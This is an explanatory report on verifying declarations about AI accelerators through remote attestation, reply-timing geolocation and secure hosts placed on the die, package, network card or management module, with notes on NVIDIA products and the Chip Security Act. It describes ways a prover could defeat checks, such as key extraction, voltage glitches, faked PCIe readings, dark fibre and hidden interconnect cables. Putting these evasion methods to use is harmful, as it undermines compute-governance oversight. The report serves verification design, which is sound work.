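# Remote and on-site inspection of AI chips: how the position of the secure host changes the work of verification

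## What has to be verified, and who checks whom

Verifying AI chips means checking what someone else has declared about the processors they use to train and run AI models. A regulator may want to check a company under national law, or a state may want to check a rival under a treaty. The two basic methods are to have the hardware send signed evidence about itself over a network and to send inspectors to look at it. How much the signed evidence proves, and how much work remains for the inspectors, depends partly on where the computer that collects the evidence is located.

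Suppose a company declares that it has 100,000 accelerators in one building, and a regulator or rival government wants to know whether that is true. Accelerators, also called AI chips here, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that has to show its compliance the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. Under a treaty, most states would be both. The check is meant to detect and deter violations, but it also lets an honest prover show its honesty. The prover therefore often wants the check to work, but doesn't want to reveal its secrets in the process.

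### The machine

A site with a hundred thousand accelerators is large but plausible. NVIDIA, which designs most of the accelerators in use, is working on a 27,500-chip installation in Japan. The company's rule of thumb is 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts, so the declared building would need about 250 megawatts.

NVIDIA's current product for such sites is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack (a tall cabinet of equipment) with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The GPUs are the accelerators, and the CPUs are general-purpose host processors that feed them data and instructions. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the platform, two GPUs and one CPU share a board, and two boards slide into the rack together as a compute tray, roughly equivalent to a server in an older data centre. Eighteen compute trays hold the 72 GPUs, and nine more trays hold switches. The declared building would need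 about 1,389 of these racks.

On each board, a chip-to-chip link connects the CPU to its two GPUs. A faster fabric called NVLink connects every GPU in the rack to every other through the switch trays, so software can treat all 72 as one big accelerator. PCIe, the ordinary standard for plugging devices into a computer, connects the processors to components such as network cards, also called network interface controllers (NICs). Data leaves the tray through the NICs for the wider data-centre network. NVIDIA's parts list for the rack has 144 NIC ports, two per GPU.

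The speeds are lopsided. Each GPU has 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 of network bandwidth, so it can exchange between six and seven times as much data with its neighbours in the rack as with everything outside. (The technical description, which is older than the product page, has 3.6 for NVLink. Published specifications move, and a declaration had better state which one it means.)

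Data can also leave the rack by more than one route. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware-enabled guarantees, describe three separate networks for the rack's predecessor. A back-end network joins racks to each other, a front-end network reaches storage and the internet, and a management network lets operators monitor the hardware through a small computer called the baseboard management controller. A monitor on one of these networks receives none of the traffic on the other two.

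### Five claims about what is there, and one about what is not

The word "configuration" loosely covers at least five claims the prover makes, any one of which can be false while the rest are true.

One thing to verify is the chips' identity, meaning that they are genuine and of the declared model. ChModels with similar names can differ a lot. Petrie and Aarne write that export controls kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying NVIDIA's H100, so it trained its V3 language model on the H800, which has about half the NVLink bandwidth.

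The verifier also has to check firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's own controllers, and its settings. Several components in a server each have their own firmware. It matters to a verifier because it can enforce a rule. Petrie and Aarne discuss firmware that would stop an accelerator from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. A chip with that firmware looks the same from the outside as a chip without it.

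The number of chips limits what the prover could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the register, and the prover then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument depends on an accurate count of the chips. An error of two per cent on 100,000 chips is 2,000 chips, about as many as the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3 in 56 days.

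Connections between chips matter because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. One proposal that Scher and Thiergart find promising would allow groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text answers but not gradients, the corrections to a model that chips exchange during training. A hidden cable or bridge device between two groups would defeat this arrangement, and Petrie and Aarne include this among the attacks they expect.

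The last of the five is location. A verifier can confirm it by visiting, or a chip might attest to its own position, for instance through the time it takes to answer servers in known places. Provers have more reason to withhold location than any of the other four. Harack and colleagues point out that a military that regards its chips as part of its strength will not want an adversary to know where all of them are. The remote method has some appeal here because it could reveal only a general area.

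A verifier could confirm all five claims and still not know whether the chips were training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather, because none of the claims concerns what the chips compute. Checking the models, data and code is an additional, harder task, and it usually depends on the hardware being as declared.

The sixth claim is that the prover has no undeclared accelerators, whether in a back room or in another province. A prover can show a verifier a rack, but it has nothing to show that would prove a second building doesn't exist. The established way to prove you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one, as Harack and colleagues observe, but nobody has an equivalent way to prove they have none.

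Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification in two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. The verifier must establish that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and separately that no undeclared uses exist, whether in the unaccounted hours of a known data centre or in a hidden one. Verifiers usually look for undeclared uses indirectly, by checking declarations, which are concrete and finite, for omissions. They also rely on the scarcity of chips. If the world's total is roughly known, every chip that a prover accounts for leaves fewer available for cheating. Secret chip production would make that total unreliable. Even so, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because techniques for spreading training over many sites make each site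 smaller and harder to spot.

### Some security vocabulary

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives the same one. A verifier who has the hash of an approved firmware version can compare it with the hash of the firmware being checked, without handling the firmware itself.

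To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature does not show that the message is true. If someone feeds a false reading to an honest signer, the signer returns it with a valid signature, and this causes much of the trouble with distant hosts.

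Chips can also sign reports if the manufacturer puts a private key inside them. That key and the circuitry around it are the chip's root of trust, and every report the chip signs depends on them. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into or alter, and that can produce signed evidence of the code it runs. NVIDIA says its Rubin platform has the first one to span a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim an earlier generation was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. This is a serious gap when the operator is the party suspected of tampering.

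A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A stronger, tamper-responsive enclosure reacts during the attack by erasing its keys or destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as someone can inspect the enclosure in person. Tamper response becomes necessary when the verifier needs the hardware to enforce a promise the prover has made about future use.

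### Who might cheat

How strong the verification must be depends on the adversary. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only when they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break the rules openly.

A firm under domestic law would normally have to cheat covertly, which limits what it can do. Its employees may talk, so it has to involve as few of them as possible. If inspectors visit at random, it can tamper only in ways that are hard to see, or with so few devices that it could plausibly report them as lost. These limits are not absolute, since dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

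A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is a much worse problem. It can assign hundreds of specialists, it controls physical access to the site, and it may have helped to design or manufacture the verification hardware, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness. The verifier's main advantage is that the state has to avoid detection. Tampering with one chip in a laboratory may be quite feasible for a state, but tampering with thousands without leaving a mark that a random inspection would find is much harder. For this reason Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a standard of tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, and considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong goal.

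A state that openly leaves a treaty has no need to hide, so it can put thousands of experts to work finding flaws in its own chips, and a flaw in one may let them compromise all of them. Everyone already knows about the breach, so more evidence adds little, and only hardware that can disable the chips still helps. A refusal to cooperate is less clear-cut. A prover that turns inspectors away has not revealed a violation, but Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could presume one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

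Checking a configuration is mostly a defence against covert cheating. The hard case for any design is a state that cheats covertly and has physical access to the chips.

### The secure host and its distance

The secure host is the computer that a verifier trusts to measure or control accelerators and to sign the results. Sources use different names for particular versions, such as "guarantee processor" in Petrie and Aarne. The secure host might be a block of circuitry on the accelerator, a NIC, a management module elsewhere in the tray, a box at the edge of the data centre or a machine in another building.

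Host distance is the number of components, links and enclosures between the secure host and the accelerator. It is close to zero for a host on the GPU's own silicon. A host at the NIC reaches the GPU over connections on the tray. A host at the edge of the building must also go through cables, one or more network switches and the NIC itself. Physical length matters little, so a host in the next room behind three switches is further away than one at the end of a long cable that runs straight to the tray. The measure is crude because it gives a switch that the operator can reprogram the same weight as a wire set in resin.

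The distance between the accelerator and the secure host may matter because a reading sent from one to the other passes through parts the prover owns, and the prover could substitute a false reading at any of them. According to Petrie and Aarne, signals that stay on the chip are much harder to modify, while a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake memory readings that cross several components over PCIe. They add that readings at the management module may be easier to fake because the module sits off the main data path. A verifier with a distant host therefore has to check every part in between, either by getting signed evidence from it or by having a person examine it.

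That argument rests on system design, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always holds. An accelerator is a complicated, proprietary product built for speed. A separate host can be small, simple and open to outside audit, so a verifier might reasonably prefer a more distant host it understands to an on-chip one it can't inspect. Enclosures also complicate the count, because sealing a whole rack keeps the prover from easily reaching the links inside it, but a bigger enclosure has more surface to attack. If the accelerator signs a reading before it leaves the chip, the parts along the way can block or delay the message but can't alter it unnoticed. Signing may be enough for the claims about identity and firmware, but it helps much less with the claim about connections, where the evidence lies partly in the cables. Distance hardly matters for the claim of absence, because even the closest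 host can't measure anything on a chip it isn't attached to.

We need to determine which claims become harder to verify as the host moves farther from the accelerator, how much extra checking each step requires, and when a more distant host is still the better choice.

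## Checking a chip from afar by remote attestation

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs nearly have the secure host on the chip itself. Each GPU can sign a report about itself, and in remote attestation a verifier elsewhere requests that report and checks it. This needs no visit and can run every day, so a verifier would normally use it first. It leaves a fair number of questions open, and the verifier would send inspectors only to settle those.

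### One attestation from start to finish

Intel (2026) describes in detail how its Trust Authority, an online checking service, attests NVIDIA GPUs. The service is meant to let customers confirm that the machines running their software are genuine and unmodified, but a regulator would follow much the same steps.

The verifier begins with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. In NVIDIA's format the nonce is 32 bytes long, which allows 2^256 values, so a prover can't prepare replies in advance. The chip has to include the nonce in the report it signs. Otherwise a prover could save a good report, change the firmware and keep sending the old report. In one version of Intel's procedure, which covers the GPU alone, software on the machine under test generates the nonce. That suits customers who control the software, but a verifier who suspects the operator has to supply the nonce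 itself.

By the time the nonce arrives, the machine has already recorded how it started up. A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In a measured boot, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains, the hardware hashes each stage and uses the hash to extend a special register. If R is the register's current value, S the next piece of code and H the hash function, the usual rule is

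R_new = H(R joined to H(S)).

Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Changing one startup stage, or swapping the order of two, gives a different final value, and nobody knows a practical way to find further code that would restore the expected value. Malicious code can still run, but it can't remove the trace of having been loaded. The register records only startup, though, so it may stay the same if someone exploits a flaw an hour later.

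Next, the chip puts the nonce, its measurements and a description of itself into a report and signs it. The GPU's driver, a program on the prover's server, collects the report and passes it on. The driver could withhold the report but could not alter it without being detected.

A signature proves little until the verifier knows that the key belongs to a real GPU and not to a program the prover wrote. The chip therefore sends a certificate, a signed statement of whose key it is. A second certificate does the same for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root certificate from the manufacturer, which the verifier already trusts. The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's own certificate expires on the last day of the year 9999, so in practice revocation is the only way to retire a chip's key.

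The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements". NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files, one for each driver version and one for each version of the VBIOS, the firmware that the GPU loads when it starts. If the measurements match, the GPU started with unaltered code released by NVIDIA.

In the last step, the verifier decides what to do with the results, based on its policy. Intel's service returns one true-or-false value for all the GPUs in a request, along with details for each GPU that show which check failed. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware, points out that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. A cloud company can refuse to send work to a machine that fails, and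 a treaty would have to specify an equivalent response.

### Putting the CPU and GPU reports together

A GPU's report covers only the GPU, but the GPU takes its data and instructions from a CPU. Intel therefore does not regard the GPU alone as a complete trusted execution environment, and recommends checking the two together.

In this combined procedure, software inside an isolated virtual machine on the CPU collects a report about that virtual machine and a report from each GPU. Intel's service checks the virtual machine's report itself and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, and Intel verifies the signature and includes the result in its own. The verifier receives a single document that depends on both companies' hardware and services.

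The CPU and GPU also exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support a protocol that ends this encryption inside the isolated virtual machine rather than in the operator's operating system. The operator's software still moves the data but can't read it or change it unnoticed. The distance between the secure host and the chip matters very little here, because the parts between them handle only ciphertext.

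### Who supplies the keys and the right answers

NVIDIA fills most of the roles in remote attestation. It makes the chip and certifies its key. It also lists three services that a verifier needs: one to check the reports, one to provide the reference values and one to give the status of certificates. Intel offers a local verifier that can check the reports on a customer's own premises, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

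This is convenient for a US regulator checking a foreign cloud company. Two rival governments would find it harder to accept, since both would have to trust an American company that one of them could put under legal pressure. The problem is worse if the prover designed the chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that customers get some protection when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate firms, because the two would have to collude to cheat. But cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

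A matching reference value also shows only which code the chip started with, not whether that code is harmless. The same article argues that a hash is useful only when it is tied to an audit or to published code. A public log of every released version would stop an operator from secretly installing a special one, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone has read the code. If a state forces a company to deploy a compromised build, a matching hash provides no assurance. Gloria Z finds the same problem in the chip's circuits. After reviewing the many objections to using trusted execution environments in AI governance, she concludes that the biggest is hardware auditability, because outsiders have no good way to confirm that a chip is built as its maker claims.

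### What a valid report proves about each claim

Attestation is best at establishing a chip's identity. A valid report shows that a key from a genuine NVIDIA chip signed the nonce, and it includes an identifier unique to that chip. A dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker can't produce such a report, so Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that inspectors screen by serial number and confirm by attestation of a powered-on chip. But the report may describe the chip less precisely than a treaty requires. The model field in Intel's sample contains "GB100", which is the name of a chip design rather than a product. NVIDIA built the H100 and the H800 from one design, so a verifier who had to tell them apart might also need the firmware version or the maker's sales records.

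The attestation report gives the driver and VBIOS versions and shows whether secure boot was on and debugging was off, so it is easy to check whether the GPU's firmware is the version a rule requires. The report does not cover the firmware on the network cards, the switches or the management controller.

Remote attestation can establish a minimum number of chips but not a maximum. If 100,000 reports arrive with 100,000 different identifiers, at least 100,000 chips exist and were running, assuming nobody has copied their keys. The verifier needs to compare identifiers across all declared sites, because otherwise a prover could use the chips in one building to answer for two. Sending all the requests within a short period also helps, because it leaves no time to move hardware.

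An attestation report reveals little about how chips are connected. GPUs that have set up encrypted links with each other can give some evidence that those links exist. But the proposal to restrict chips to small groups depends on there being no fast links between groups, and a GPU can't attest that nobody has run a cable from the network card beside it. To check that, someone has to trace the cables, or a secure host has to be placed where the traffic passes.

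An ordinary attestation does not prove where a chip is, because the signature is equally valid from Texas or Shenzhen. The verifier has to time the reply to learn more about the chip's location.

A GPU that is switched off, disconnected from the network or missing from the register sends no report, so the verifier cannot tell from attestation alone whether it exists. Attestation can narrow the search for undeclared chips only if the verifier already has a list of chips from the manufacturer. The verifier can then ask the owner about each listed chip that has stopped replying.

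### From one chip to a cluster

In 2024, attesting a whole cluster was still an open research problem. Each chip could sign a report about itself, but even valid reports from every chip do not show which chips are working together or what sits between them. The largest AI models also need many GPUs at once, so a trusted environment around a single GPU was too small for the workloads most relevant to a treaty. The cluster's CPUs, switches and network cards produce their evidence in other formats.

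Vendors have since enlarged the unit they can protect and attest. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed single-GPU modes for its Hopper generation and for the B200, from the following Blackwell generation. They also listed one larger mode, which covered eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that join them. NVIDIA now supports up to eight GPUs together on its HGX B200 and B300 servers, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain for the Vera Rubin NVL72 that covers the whole rack, including the links between its processors.

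Some attestation services don't cover every chip that can be attested. In June 2026 Intel listed only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supported, with at most eight in a request, so checking the declared building of 100,000 chips would take 12,500 requests, a trivial load for software. NVIDIA's fleet service, described below, attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but only monitors Hoppers, although Hoppers can produce attestation reports and Intel's service accepts them. Hoppers have been on sale the longest, and a verifier would encounter many of them.

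The rack is the largest unit that NVIDIA advertises, and the declared building would have well over a thousand racks. NVIDIA has separate attestation documents for network devices, so a verifier could also collect reports from many of the parts between the racks and try to combine them all into a picture of the cluster. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, called the existing tools a patchwork. He proposed extending them to the whole data centre and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders could check. He thinks this needs more research, and it also needs standards, because governments can't write an agreement around a property that nobody has defined precisely. The rack-scale products address some of the research problem but do little for the standards.

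Larger units also make false alarms more expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that AI supercomputers have almost no slack, and that one wrong signal could condemn hardware worth millions. If each daily check wrongly failed one chip in 10,000, the declared building would produce ten false alarms a day. A verifier who treated each as a violation would soon lose the prover's cooperation.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

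To check a chip's location, a trusted server called a landmark, whose own location is known, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark.

Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The challenge has to travel out and the reply has to come back, so if t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the distance d obeys

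d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometres.

A reply after 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 kilometres. The true distance is usually much less, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A strict verifier would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, since a radio link can be faster than ordinary fibre.

The landmark should be physically close to the chip, though the secure host mostly doesn't need to be. If a landmark 20 kilometres from a data centre gets its reply in 0.3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 30 kilometres of the landmark. A reply to a landmark 2,000 kilometres away would take at least 20 milliseconds, and might take 30 with ordinary detours. A 30-millisecond reply only proves that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a circle with ten thousand times the area. Using several landmarks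 helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The time the chip spends computing its reply also adds to the delay the landmark measures. A millisecond spent signing has the same effect on that delay as another 100 kilometres of distance, so a location scheme needs a quick cryptographic reply.

Locating a chip by timing is less precise than satellite positioning. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives timing a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, against 3 to 100 metres for GPS and 50 to 500 metres for methods that use mobile-phone masts. IAPS still prefers timing because a GPS device works out and reports its own position, and an attacker can feed it false satellite signals for about $200. Satellite signals also reach the inside of a data centre poorly.

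A prover can always make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but that doesn't help if the prover has to show that the chip is near a declared site. Making a chip seem closer is harder but possible. IAPS warns about dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. It could fool a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one who applies the limit above, because signals in it can't travel faster than light. The prover might also take over a landmark and fake the measurement there. In response, Avellar and Grunewald propose a dense network of landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely, and a register that ties each chip to a declared site. With the register, the verifier can put a landmark next to where the chip should be instead of searching for a chip that could be anywhere.

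For export controls, a rough location is often good enough. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away if the signal travels through fibre, or 600 if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A rough location is not enough when a site is 20 kilometres from a border, or when an inspector needs to know which of two neighbouring buildings holds the chip.

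Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had given a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a scheme and run it for several years. Even spread over only 100,000 chips, the highest annual figure would come to $125 per chip, which is little for such expensive hardware. Timing works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips between the factory and the data centre, where smugglers have good opportunities.

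### Tracking in current products and in US law

NVIDIA now offers only a partial version of this, for free. Its Fleet Intelligence service began as a way for operators to monitor their own GPUs. Operators install a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA says that, daily or on demand, the agent obtains measurements signed on the device and sends them to NVIDIA, which passes or fails them. The agent's code is public, and the agent can't change the server's settings.

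On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and NVIDIA also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not disclosed a start date or any penalties for customers who refuse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in optical fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond.

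EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool judges location from communication delay and from server telemetry, the operating data that the agent gathers. The delay deserves more trust than the telemetry, because the prover can't send signals faster than light but owns the server on which the agent runs. Software designed to help an operator won't necessarily resist tampering by that operator.

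Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were untested and might be infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). There is no written record of this and NVIDIA did not comment, but its November announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

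The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. In early December, the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Eastland reported few changes to the bill in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

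The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce a year from enactment to require chip security mechanisms, which can be software, firmware, hardware or physical. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would count, so Commerce could comply without having anyone time a chip's replies. A second stage, with stronger mechanisms, might not arrive until about four years after enactment. The duty to report may be more useful to a verifier. Companies would have to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, and when they find signs of tampering. They would get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism first, but after that they would have to explain why a chip was not responding.

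### When the prover can touch the hardware

Researchers with physical access to current hardware have defeated its attestation. In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to protect AI companies against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the CPU's trusted environment to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in the CPU can weaken the GPU's protection. They want accelerators that control their own memory isolation and have tamper protection around the cores and memory. Such features take years to develop and won't appear in chips that customers already own.

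Cloud customers can accept this exclusion because they mostly worry about the operator's software and staff. When the operator is the suspect, the exclusion nearly defeats verification that relies on attestation alone.

One reply is that the prover has to repeat the attack on every chip, because each GPU has its own key and breaking one does not by itself break the next. If a specialist needed a day per chip, which is only a guess, two thousand chips would take eight or nine people a year. That might deter a company, but a state could easily employ that many specialists. The reply also fails if the prover finds a flaw common to every chip or obtains the manufacturer's signing keys.

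Tamper evidence is a better answer to covert cheating, but it works only if somebody checks the enclosures, which requires random inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper variant in which the regulator picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Meeting the short deadline shows that the chips were in the country, and an expert can examine them on arrival. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that embassy staff would need training and secure storage. A rival state would be unlikely to agree to send its chips to an American embassy, but a neutral laboratory might be acceptable.

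With these additions, attestation only has to make an attack slow and visible enough that an occasional inspection has a good chance of catching it. There are few public estimates of what an attack costs per chip, so it is uncertain whether current GPUs meet even that lower standard.

### What a failure looks like

The most common failure will be a missing report, and most missing reports will have innocent causes. Some chips will simply break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate the declared building would lose 450 chips a year, more than one a day. The checking service can also fail. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. If every chip stops reporting at the same moment, the verifier should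 suspect the network or the service. If forty chips from one row stop reporting and never resume, the verifier should ask to see them, including any that the prover says are broken.

A chip running outdated firmware produces a report with a valid signature and an old version number. Usually the operator has just been slow to update. But if the old version has a known vulnerability, the rest of the report is less reliable too, because someone may have used the vulnerability to falsify it. The verifier can set a deadline for updating and give the report less weight until the operator installs the update.

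A revoked key is more serious, but it does not prove cheating. The certificate check returns a status other than "good", and the result includes a field for the reason. The manufacturer may have learned that someone extracted this key, or it may have found a weakness in a whole production run. Revoking the keys of a whole run could disqualify thousands of honestly operated chips at once, and the verifier would have to rely on site visits until the owner replaced them.

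A compromised device that still produces a valid report is the dangerous case, because every field is in order and the overall result comes back as true. The verifier can catch it only by comparing the report with other evidence, such as the same identifier appearing at two sites within a minute or a reply taking too long for the declared location. Otherwise, someone has to open the rack to discover that the chip sending the daily reports is not there.

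## Placing the secure host inside the server

A GPU's signed report depends on NVIDIA's own code and reveals little about the GPU's connections. A verifier who wants more could add a secure host to the server, ideally a small computer that outsiders can audit.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which adds a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure to an AI chip. The processor runs open-source code, sits between the chip and the rest of the world, and signs statements about what the chip does. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor, and could optionally destroy the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The circuit that triggers this would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it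 off remotely.

An earlier version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), gave every accelerator its own processor and enclosure, and tampering always destroyed the chip. It also reported work on a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 version makes destruction optional and lets several chips share a processor. Under this looser definition, many existing server parts could serve as the guarantee processor.

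### On the accelerator die

A host built into the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, called a die, could read the chip's memory, the instructions it receives and the counters that tally its operations. It could also monitor every link that leaves the chip, including NVLink. Only wiring within the silicon would connect the host to the accelerator, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine to alter it. Petrie and Aarne add that a prover would struggle to divert chips from the factory before they got their hosts, because the factory prints both from the same mask.

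NVIDIA's GPUs already contain processors that might serve as the secure host. Each GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small cores based on the open RISC-V design, and some of them act as a control processor with access to everything on the chip. NVIDIA might be able to convert these with a firmware update, so the closest position could also be one of the quickest to deploy on existing chips. But only NVIDIA could do this, because the chip rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature.

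Firmware can be attacked too. In a voltage glitch, the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, which may make an unprotected chip accept altered firmware. Chip designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the secure host across the die as thousands of small security blocks, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Ansari gives fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100. The drawback is that no single tamper-proof boundary protects all the blocks. The cheapest option is to reuse the chip's existing performance counters, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters,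 which engineers designed for debugging.

### In the accelerator's package

Modern accelerators combine several dies in one package. The host could be a chiplet, which is a small die beside the main one, or it could be part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies where the accelerator keeps the model and its intermediate results. In either case, only the short wiring inside the package lies between the host and the accelerator.

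A host in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could take snapshots of the work in progress and recompute a random sample of results to check that the accelerator performed the operations the prover declared. All leading accelerators need HBM, and Petrie and Aarne expect a host built into it to transfer between designs more easily than most other options. The host would miss data that the accelerator keeps on its own die. A prover might try to hide something there, but the space is far too small for a large model.

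Current HBM has little or no programmable circuitry. In Samsung's standard HBM, the bottom die of the stack handles only basic data and testing functions. That may change, because the hardware news site ServeTheHome reported that Samsung is developing custom stacks whose bottom die takes over some of the accelerator's functions. A data centre can't retrofit a chiplet or a new memory stack, because the manufacturer bonds both into the package.

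### On the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to modify. It is a separate component that a data centre can replace with another company's, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. It already has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and the models they describe handle up to 100 gigabytes per second. Amazon already relies on NICs for security, using its Nitro cards to isolate customers' virtual machines.

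The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack could exchange gradients entirely over NVLink, and a host on the NIC would receive none of that traffic. A single rack of chips as fast as DeepSeek's would need about 1,593 days to repeat the 56-day training of V3, but with chips ten times as fast, the rack would need about 159 days. The NICs would carry only the incoming training data and the outgoing model.

How much this matters depends on the rule. If the rule limits groups to 128 chips, a 72-chip rack is allowed anyway, and hosts on the NICs can monitor traffic between racks. Someone still has to confirm that no NVLink cable runs from one rack to the next. If the rule concerns what a model is trained on or how, a host on the NIC misses most of the evidence.

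The NIC can also read the accelerator's memory directly over PCIe, though a sophisticated prover may be able to fake the answers. When an H100 starts in confidential mode, however, it blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory, according to an account in ACM Queue by people involved in the design. This protects customers' data from the operator, but it also prevents the verifier's host from reading that memory. NVIDIA could create an exception, and Petrie and Aarne think it may have to do so anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Even a NIC from another company would then depend on NVIDIA's cooperation.

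A NIC is also much easier to separate from the accelerator than a block on the same die. The prover could remove the declared accelerator and connect a different one to the same NIC. To prevent this, the host would have to require the accelerator to authenticate with its own key, or an enclosure would have to hold the NIC and accelerator together.

### On a management module

In the NVL72, the management module is a plug-in card close to an industry standard, so replacing it with a secure host is fairly easy and doesn't slow the accelerators down. A host could also go into a spare PCIe slot. The trays of the Blackwell NVL72 have eight slots for drives, and operators may not use them all.

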